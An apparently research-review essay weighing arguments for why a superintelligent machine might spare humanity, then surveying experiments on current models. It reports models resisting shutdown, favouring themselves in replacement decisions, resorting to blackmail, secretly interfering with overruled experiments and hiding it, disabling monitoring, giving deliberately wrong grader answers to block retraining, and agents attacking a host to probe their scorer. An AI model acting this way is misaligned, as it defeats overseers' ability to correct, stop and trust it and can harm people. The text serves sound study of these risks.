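| Prudential: a stronger power may judge the machine | The machine may be in a simulation, or somebody may have hidden a trap in its code. Aliens, a concealed AI loyal to people, or humans in other branches of the multiverse may respond to how it behaves. Machines that it builds may treat it as it treated its own makers. |
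| Prudential: people may be useful | The machine may discover a use for people later. Respecting their property could help it trade with other machines. People could go on producing training data. |
| Prudential: the machine may be mistaken | It may not fully understand its own goal, or may have dropped a minus sign somewhere. |

None of the letter's headings appeals to curiosity, though training data and undiscovered uses come close.

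The reasons based on usefulness are the easiest to rebut. One LessWrong commenter, replying as a machine that only wants to make squiggles, said it would keep people "in some form" while it was unsure whether they could help. But it expected to work out the best strategy eventually and warned them not to rely on its uncertainty for long. Another user took the machine's side and recommended keeping a few thousand people in a space habitat, where it could shut off life support if they caused trouble. *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don’t Turn Off the Simulation*, a similar letter, adds that people might notice the machine's blind spots, though a better machine would have fewer.

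### Whether intelligence leads to morality

People who reason well about physics make fewer mistakes about physics, so a machine that reasoned better than any philosopher might make fewer mistakes about ethics. If it is wrong to kill people for their copper, the machine would presumably find that out. The philosopher Leonard Dung cites Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the 20th century supported the Nazis. But those scientists had grown up among other people and shared most of their feelings about cruelty, so their example doesn't show that intelligence alone would be enough.

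Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that the machine would be an expert on ethics. Dung (2024) explains in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A machine that wants only paperclips could still turn people into paperclips after writing an excellent paper on why that would be monstrous. In a passage that *The domain of orthogonality* quotes, Bostrom even allows that some moral facts might motivate anyone who fully understood them. This is compatible with his defence of the thesis, because a machine could be superb at planning but lack some faculty that full understanding requires.

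Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that warnings about superintelligence rely on two different ideas of intelligence. They find the orthogonality thesis plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. But they argue that a machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, the ability to think about anything people can think about, including whether one's goals are worth having.

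Müller and Cannon give the example of a machine that plays Go. While it considers only moves on the board, it is not dangerous. To become dangerous, it must realise that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise these things couldn't also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that other things matter more than winning, and let the child win.

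Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider such thoughts but would reject them. Intelligence includes the ability to reject false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. A machine that values only its victories at Go would take the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal, to mean that killing everyone would reduce the number of games it wins. That is false if the number stays the same. The machine could understand that people mean something else, but it would have no reason to care.

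Häggström concedes that part of his case is circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. His answer assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed final goal, which is what his opponents dispute.

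### Four conditions for a moral rescue

Moral truth could save people only if objective moral truths existed, the machine could learn them, and learning them made it act on them. Häggström calls these three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The moral truths would also have to favour keeping people alive.

Philosophers disagree about the first and third conditions. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment necessarily motivates the person who makes it. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both, but Dung thinks people who hold the first are less likely to hold the second, which would make the share lower.

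Dung also argues that internalism would protect nobody even if it were true. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could write brilliantly about the wrongness of cruelty and feel no reluctance to be cruel. They deny only that he sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong, because they think a real moral judgment would motivate him. Likewise, if a machine said that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, internalists would conclude that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

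A more practical objection comes from the philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses. Railton suggests that a mind may learn to notice what matters morally and what counts as evidence through connected processes, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers might find it hard to build a superintelligence without moral sensitivity. Dung replies that this sensitivity is still an ability, not a goal, and that developers can train AI systems to maximise almost any reward, even a pointless one. Some AI video-game players, for example, have learned to circle endlessly because it earned them points. But Dung leaves open whether a system could learn a wide range of complex real-world tasks from just any reward.

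*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating the orthogonality thesis as a forecast. Dung defends the thesis well as a claim about what is possible, but Railton's suggestion is about what training is likely to produce, so testing his suggestion would take experiments.

The fourth condition could fail too. Suppose the true morality is to maximise pleasure, and the machine is motivated by it. People are an inefficient way of producing pleasure, so the machine would convert them and everything else into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom considered a compromise in which people would keep the Milky Way while a hundred billion other galaxies became hedonium. Müller and Cannon see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't endorse it.

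Even if all four conditions held, the machine would have a moral reason to serve people, rather than just spare them, only if the moral truths gave people a right to make their own decisions.

### The machine that may be in a test

Hinton's "Volkswagen effect" could also benefit people, since a machine that seemed to have taken over the world might behave well because it suspected it was still being tested. Miller and colleagues add that if people eventually build a friendly superintelligence, their descendants may simulate the present period many times, for research or as video games. There could then be far more simulated machines that seem able to destroy humanity than real ones that can.

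Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, turns this into a plan. If people build a friendly superintelligence and settle much of the universe, they would use a small share of their resources to simulate young AIs that take over the world. To pass the test, an AI must leave people alive and free on Earth. Before it becomes clever enough to work out whether the world is real, it must also rewrite its own code so that it will never harm them. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails gets at most a server to run on.

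Let p be the chance that the machine is in such a test, R the reward for passing and C what it gives up by sparing people if the world is real. Sparing people is worthwhile if

p × R > (1 − p) × C.

When p is small, this condition is roughly p × R > C. If the machine would give up one planet and could gain ten, it should spare people if it thinks the chance of a test is above about 9%. For a reward of 1,000 planets, a 0.1% chance would be enough.

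The machine needs a reason to think the tests exist. Suppose that out of every 100 civilisations like ours, 99 lose control to a machine and one succeeds and runs 1,000 tests. There are then about ten machines in tests for every one that has really taken over, so p is about 91%. More tests make p larger, but the testers have to provide the resources for them. If each of the 99 real machines gives up a planet by sparing people, the successful civilisation must give away more than 99 planets in total. It could give ten planets to each of ten machines or one planet to each of a hundred.

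Nate Soares thinks success may be much rarer than that. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, he suggests that, from where we are now, success could require 75 quantum events, each with even odds, to all go our way. By the calculation above, the survivors would then have to give up about 4 × 10²² planets to save one Earth. Matolcsi doubts that the odds are that bad. He also thinks the machine should consider how often civilisations like ours succeed, not only what could still happen from our present position.

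The machine may also give up more than a planet by sparing people, because it might take longer to start spreading through space if it couldn't turn Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's estimate that each year of delay puts one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of reach, and thinks competition from aliens could raise the loss to one part in a hundred million. If 99 civilisations failed for every one that succeeded, the successful one would have to give up about a millionth of everything it had to make up for a year's delay. That is about ten times the share he thinks people could quite easily be persuaded to give.

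### A tester who wants people dead

A machine that takes the idea of a test seriously has to consider other testers too. A civilisation of machines looking for ruthless allies, for example, might give ten planets to any AI that destroys its makers. The table shows what the machine can expect to gain by sparing people if a friendly tester would give it ten planets for doing so, a hostile one would give it ten for destroying them, and sparing people in the real world would mean giving up one.

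| Chance of a friendly tester | Chance of a hostile tester | Chance that the world is real | Expected gain from sparing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 2.3 planets |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.4 planets |
| 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.5 planets |

If the two testers are equally likely, their rewards cancel and the machine does better to take the planet. This is a version of an old objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite, and critics replied that there might equally be a god who rewards unbelief.

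To break the tie, the machine would need evidence that one tester was more likely than the other. Matolcsi argues that the descendants of people have at least as much reason as anyone to simulate this moment in Earth's history. He wrote his essay partly as evidence for the machine that somebody wanted to run these tests before anyone knew how things would turn out. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* suggests another difference between the testers. Stronger agents might test strong ones on how they treat the weak, which gives the strong a motive to protect the weak.

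Soares sees no particular reason to expect that testers would reward a machine for being nice to people. But a tester who wanted something unrelated wouldn't remove the machine's reason to please a friendly one. If a tester wanted giant gold obelisks, the machine could build them on Mars and leave people alone on Earth. Only a tester who wanted people dead, or thought sparing them was a waste, would give the machine a reason not to spare them. The argument for sparing people is therefore better than the comparison with Pascal suggests, provided that the machine takes it seriously.

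A machine may not be swayed by the possibility that it is being tested in a simulation. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment by default* agreed that a superintelligence would spare people if it saw even a one in 100,000 chance that killing them would lead to something really bad for it. But he put the probability that it would see such a chance at only about 3%, mostly for reasons unrelated to tests. Matolcsi admits that some very politically shrewd people would never give up anything because of an argument about simulations, and that a machine might be like them.

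### What the testers could buy

The testers would have to give away far more if they wanted more than human survival. If serving people required the machine to hand over half the universe, and half of all civilisations succeeded, each successful civilisation would have to give away more than half of its own universe. Matolcsi accepts this point, which Soares had made, and therefore asks for only one planet.

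Matolcsi thinks people could get much more from a machine that wanted only to survive. If it built a successor that shared people's goals and handed over power, the testers would guarantee its survival. If it kept power but spared people, they would give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harmed people unnecessarily, at most 25%. Suppose the machine thinks it is equally likely to be in a test or the real world, and that in the real world it would certainly survive if it kept power but have a 90% chance if it gave power up. Its overall chance of survival is then 95% if it hands over power and 75% if it only spares people. This gives the machine a reason to serve people, or at least to build a successor that will. But Matolcsi concedes that the machine might prefer to conquer the universe and run its own simulations, in which every copy of itself survived.

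### Aliens, traps and grandchildren

The same questions of probability apply to the other stronger powers in the letter. Miller and colleagues point out that any aliens already watching Earth have let biological life continue, so they evidently don't object to it, whereas they might object to a machine that turned everything into paperclips. But the aliens have also let people drive other species to extinction, so the machine might conclude that they don't punish causing extinctions.

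The suggestion about hidden code is more practical. Miller and colleagues compare it to a feigned retreat, in which an army pretends to be beaten so that the enemy will attack recklessly. A machine that understood its own code could look for the trap, and would have reason to do so before acting against humans.

They also suggest that a machine that spared its makers would help establish a custom that would protect it from its own creations. If Salib is right about the danger from successors, the machine would have reason to want such a custom. But a successor that could safely destroy its maker would gain nothing by following the custom unless it, too, expected someone stronger to judge it.

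### People as objects of interest

People might be worth keeping because they are interesting. The machine learned from text they wrote, and there may be nothing like them for many light years. A machine that wanted to understand intelligence, or its own origins, could learn things from people that it couldn't learn from lifeless matter.

*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues that a machine could investigate the world without feeling fascinated, just as a chess program wins without a human player's determination. A machine that did value interesting things could probably use the same matter and energy to make something more interesting than people, such as a thousand new kinds of mind.

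Studying people also has diminishing returns. If the machine learned half of what remained to be known about them every year, less than a thousandth would be left after ten years. People would go on doing new things, but the machine would need to find these worth the resources it spent on supporting people.

A machine that kept people alive out of curiosity could also harm them. *If Anyone Builds It* imagines a machine that preserves human brains in something like amber, stores a digital record of where people's atoms were, or occasionally runs copies of them under controlled conditions. A defender of the argument could answer that a machine interested in human societies would have reason to leave them free, since a biologist learns more about how elephants live by watching wild ones than caged ones. But biologists also do experiments, and a machine that wanted to know how societies respond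 to famine might cause one. Curiosity gives a machine a reason to spare some people, or to keep a record of them, but no reason to do what they ask.

### When the machine knows where it is

The moral and prudential reasons don't depend on the machine needing people's labour, so self-sufficiency alone wouldn't remove them. A machine with its own power stations might still be in a simulation, and killing people might still be wrong. But the machine would have reason to fear a stronger power only while it thought such a power might exist, and people would stop being useful as a source of data or advice once it learned to do without them.

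If Häggström's three conditions held, moral truth would be an unusually durable reason for a self-improving machine, because the machine would understand it better and act on it more reliably as it became more intelligent. If they don't hold, greater intelligence would only make the machine better at pursuing whatever goal it has. Häggström also mentions an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong, that the goals of self-improving machines settle at one of a limited number of resting points. Developers would then need to start a machine with goals close enough to a good resting point.

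The possibility of being tested gives the machine less reason to spare people as it improves. Matolcsi expects it to become more confident that it is in the real world as it spreads through space, since testers would be unlikely to simulate so much. Once it put the chance of a test below 9%, a reward of ten planets would no longer be enough to make it spare people. He therefore wants it to change its own code early, so that it would still keep its promise after the reason for making it had gone.

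Häggström gives a similar example of a machine with good reason to change its final goal. A stronger AI captures a paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, the stronger AI will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, the stronger AI will make and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its goal. (It might refuse if it followed functional decision theory, a disputed account of rational choice whose supporters want agents to be immune to such blackmail.)

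The stronger AI in this example can read the paperclip machine's code and check that it has really changed. A machine that only suspects a test would have to change itself without help and make sure its successors kept the change. Matolcsi acknowledges that this would basically require solving the alignment problem. He would let the machine take as long as it needed, but it would have to succeed without becoming clever enough to find out whether anyone was testing it.

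## What present AI systems do when serving conflicts with another goal

No self-sufficient machine exists to test. Researchers can test present AI systems by giving a model a job and then telling it to stop, or by letting it find out that somebody plans to replace it. These models all run on computers that people own, power and repair, so the results are evidence about the models' motives, not about what a machine independent of people would do.

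A model that ignores an order to stop may do so because it wants to survive. It may instead treat the order as an obstacle to finishing its task, like the coffee robot. Or it may be acting out a part it learned from its training text, which includes many stories about AI systems that turn on their makers. Researchers can try to tell these explanations apart by changing one feature of a test at a time.

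| Change to the test | Wish to survive | Zeal for the task | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order to stop comes after the task is finished | Still resists | Complies | Depends on the story |
| The model learns that people will delete it for good | Resists more | Little difference | May resist more, if that suits the part |
| The AI in the scenario has a different name | Little difference | Little difference | May behave differently |

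### An order to stop in the middle of a job

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models recordings of unfinished programming work and inserted an order to stop. The order came in six versions, from a plain request to a warning that the model had nearly used up its budget of text. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from its authorised operator. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to stop about 2% of the time.

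The rate varied widely between models, and it often rose when the models could not check the order. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For the last column, the researchers hid an order to stop in a file or query result that the model read during the task, so the right response was to keep working.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a planted order |
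|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When the models could not check whether an order to stop was genuine, Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine orders and obeyed only one of the planted ones, while Gemini did roughly the reverse. Some apparent resistance may be caution on the operator's behalf, since a model that obeys every order to stop will also obey a stranger's. Once Fable 5 could check, it stopped every time, which suggests it had not been using doubt as an excuse to keep running.

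Other models kept working even after confirming a shutdown order. In recordings of real developers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after a successful check. Kimi confirmed one order but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. In another trial, it treated the budget warning as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

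Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the reasons the models gave for not stopping. In the developers' sessions, the stated reason was that the task came first in 26% of failures and that it was nearly finished in 8%. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason, at 39%, was that the order to stop looked suspicious. The main categories do not include a wish to keep existing. But in a third set of tasks, fixing bugs, the models gave no reason in about half the failures, and a model's explanation may not be the real reason it kept going.

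If zeal for the task explains the resistance, a model should also resist more as it gets closer to finishing. Failures on the bug-fixing tasks did rise, from 0.3% near the beginning of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On Terminal-Bench, however, they peaked in the middle, and in the developers' sessions they hardly changed.

These tests begin after the model receives the order, so a model that talked its operator out of giving the order would get a perfect score, as Biyani and colleagues acknowledge. They also gave the models their goals in the prompt, so the results provide little evidence about any goals the models had picked up in training.

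### Palisade's maths problems

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, found much higher rates of shutdown resistance in 2025. It gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down (Thorstad, 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Palisade counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer more problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

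Resistance rates depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's message told the models to comply with a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if doing so interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that shutdown had priority over any other instruction.

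In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda argue that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They ran each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure.

| What happens in the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| A shutdown notice interrupts the task | 7% |
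| The instructions also say in advance that the model must comply | 84% |
| The instructions say that shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| As in the row above, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| The order to shut down comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a strong wish to survive. Such a wish should have affected the model's behaviour when it learned that it would be wiped, and should have persisted once the maths was done. The same clarified instructions and the same change of timing also produced full compliance in o3 and o4-mini, in 500 trials of each version.

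A weak wish to avoid shutdown could still exist, since no failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that it often doubted the test. In 89% of the trials where it had been warned to comply and didn't, its reasoning included doubts about whether the shutdown notice was part of the real puzzle. If a model doesn't believe the threat, its behavior can't show how it would respond to a real one.

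A Palisade researcher replied that the two teams largely agreed, because Palisade had never claimed that a will to live explained the results. He thought the behaviour came substantially from a drive to complete tasks. But he noted that Palisade's strongest wording had not eliminated resistance in every model. He added that a long enough search can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, so it matters how hard people searched. Palisade had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

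One of Palisade's results does point towards survival as a motive. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reports that models resisted more when Palisade told them that they would never run again. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found no such effect, but their instructions had already made the models comply every time, which left little room to detect one. Palisade itself has said that the lack of "robust explanations" is "not ideal", according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*.

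### Whether zeal for the task is reassuring

Readers of the DeepMind post disputed its implications. One objected that a clear instruction doesn't stop a model from working out that shutdown would defeat its goal, and only gives it a higher-priority goal. Developers can add such an instruction for shutdown, but they can't list every other harmful act that might help with some task.

One of the researchers answered that a model may resist shutdown for either of two reasons. Shutdown would interrupt its current task, or training may have left it with a general tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. He thought the first reason was enough to explain the results. The commenter replied that the first reason was the one that worried him, because a model only has to think harder to notice that it applies to almost every task.

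The researcher is right that the evidence gives no sign of a general tendency. But the coffee robot didn't need one to resist its off switch. Unlike that robot, most present models stop when the instructions are clear, even though this leaves the task undone.

### A model that judges its own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for a self-preservation bias that models might not report. They asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on standard tests. Each model answered 1,000 such questions twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of its proposed successor. The test scores were the same both times, so a consistent model would give the same answer in both roles. They counted how often a model recommended keeping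 the old system when cast as the old system, but installing the new one when cast as the new one.

Most of the models did this more than 40% of the time. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a fast version of Grok 4. A biased model would bring up the risk and expense of switching, which the question hadn't mentioned, when it played the old system, but dismiss the same concerns when it played the new one. The bias was strongest when the two systems' scores were close, and it weakened when models reasoned for longer before answering. The rate for one version of Qwen fell from 76.6% to 33.2% with training in extended reasoning.

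Migliarini and colleagues call this self-preservation, but the models are defending a role that the prompt has just assigned. They argue just as readily for the proposed successor, which isn't running yet and so has no existence to protect. The bias shrank when the prompt presented the successor as a continuation of the old system and grew when it presented the successor as a competitor, which also suggests that the models were responding to how the prompt described the role.

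The bias could still do harm. It persisted even when keeping the old system created a security risk, and a model that manages a company's software may well be asked to advise on its own replacement.

### Blackmail and the stories behind it

For Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, researchers gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business goal and access to a fictional company's email, according to Chin. A model could learn from the messages that an executive planned to shut it down later that day and was having an affair. The researchers had deliberately removed less harmful ways for it to pursue its goal. Most models resorted to blackmail, corporate spying or something similar in at least some trials, and Anthropic has since said that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a more extreme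 scenario from the same study, in which an executive was trapped in a room with falling oxygen and models often failed to report the emergency. The researchers called that scenario "highly improbable".

The models' written reasoning often sounds like zeal for the task. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample in which a model with the goal of serving American interests argues that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", treating its own survival purely as a means to that goal. Apollo Research's tests of OpenAI's o1, which Chin also describes, fit this reading. The model tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of trials when it was strongly instructed to pursue a goal, and in fewer than 1% without such instructions.

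Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, think that role-play explains much of the blackmail. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, with very little training in which the model used tools on its own. They suggest that in the blackmail test the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Changing the name does not change the task or the threat, so neither zeal for the task nor a wish to survive can easily explain the difference.

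They then tried to change what the model expected of an AI. They wrote stories in which AIs behave well, none of them about blackmail. Training a model on these stories and on documents about Anthropic's constitution reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Training on examples close to the test was surprisingly ineffective by comparison. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced misbehaviour across several tests only from 22% to 15%, although examples that also explained the AI's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%. A set of examples in which the model advised people about their own dilemmas worked as well as a set 28 times as large made up of near-copies of the test.

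The stories are weaker evidence for role-play than the change of name is. A model can learn values as well as a role from a story, and better values would reduce blackmail whatever had caused it before. Chin also notes that Claude was much more likely to blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real. One would expect the opposite if it had been knowingly play-acting. The role-play would have to be more like a habit that the model falls into without regarding the scene as fiction.

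Role-play and zeal may also combine, since a model may have learned to play a machine that will do anything to finish its job. It would make no difference to the executive in the emails whether the machine that threatened him was sincere.

### Acting for the sake of something else

Some recent results fit none of the three explanations very well. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. In every case the other AI had refused on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance, so the correct answer was no. They then varied what they told the models about how the answer would be used.

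When the prompt said that developers would use a "no" to train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview answered "yes" 85.6% of the time. When the prompt said that developers would use a "yes" to train future models out of complying, it gave the wrong answer only 16.7% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 74.4% and 3.3%. When given an explicit option to decline, the Claude models mostly took it, but Opus 4.8 still answered "yes" 16.7% of the time.

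Opus 4.8's task as judge was to answer correctly, and its answer had no bearing on whether it would keep running. It seems to have been protecting a value rather than its own survival. In some of its reasoning, it described the training as a change to its own future versions, which is close to goal preservation. In other passages, it objected to discouraging any AI from refusing harmful requests. Models from other companies answered wrongly in only 1% to 14% of cases. However, Lynch and colleagues had picked transcripts about matters that Claude models tend to care about, so this doesn't show that the other models are more reliable judges.

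In another of their scenarios, a model worked on a fictional research project after its team had overruled its ethical objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and hid what it had done in 11. Most of the other models also interfered in some trials, but they almost always told the team. Open interference still overrides people's decision, as the hospital machine does, but people can reverse it, whereas they must first discover secret interference. The researchers deliberately searched for scenarios that produced failures, so these rates don't show how often models would do such things in ordinary use.

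Models may also protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports on University of California research in which models acted to keep other models running. Self-preservation would not explain this behavior. The researchers suggested that the models might have learned it from human writing, in which people protect their families and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents.

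### The agents that studied their scorer

The experiments so far were all designed to provoke a conflict. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's summary of their findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents apparently attacked to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

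This looks more like zeal for a high score than a wish to survive. An agent that wants to do a task well needs the scoring details only if they help with the task, whereas an agent that wants a high score may care about little else. Such an agent resembles the machine that learned to please people because its makers had trained it on people's ratings. According to Chin, Palisade had suggested something similar about shutdown. Developers train models on maths and programming by rewarding correct final answers, which may also reward working around obstacles.

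The agents' motive is still only inferred. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the agents' own records are not entirely reliable evidence of their goals.

### Orders that people can still enforce

An operator can shut down a present model without its cooperation. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and once a day tells them all to stop, but 0.3% carry on. The company could end the programs of those 30 agents each day. If the agents had their own computers and power stations, the same 0.3% would be much more serious.

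But the rate might change if people lost control of the computers. Like the pi machine, a model may comply only while people have that control, and these tests couldn't distinguish it from one that would keep complying afterward. Researchers can try to make a model believe that it has escaped human control, but then they have to find out whether it believed them.

Thorstad thinks that Palisade's results offer little support for fears of catastrophe. The models were doing maths problems and could do no significant harm, one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the resistance that persisted under clearer instructions, and he considers most of the other results closer to evidence against widespread resistance. He is right that maths problems are far removed from catastrophe, but for the same reason the results offer little reassurance. A model that gives up a maths problem when told to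 loses very little, and Tarsney's calculation suggests that what a machine stands to gain from resisting matters a great deal.

No present model rewrites itself without human direction, but developers replace their models often, and the new version can behave quite differently from the old one. In tests by Migliarini and colleagues, GPT-5.1 favoured its assigned role 20.3% of the time, and GPT-5.2 did so three times as often. By contrast, Anthropic reports that the blackmail rate in its tests of Claude models fell from up to 96% for Opus 4 to zero for every model since Haiku 4.5. In both cases, people could compare the versions.

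Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on situations much like the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on. A self-improving machine that checked its successors only against familiar cases could approve one that had learned to behave well in those cases but few others.
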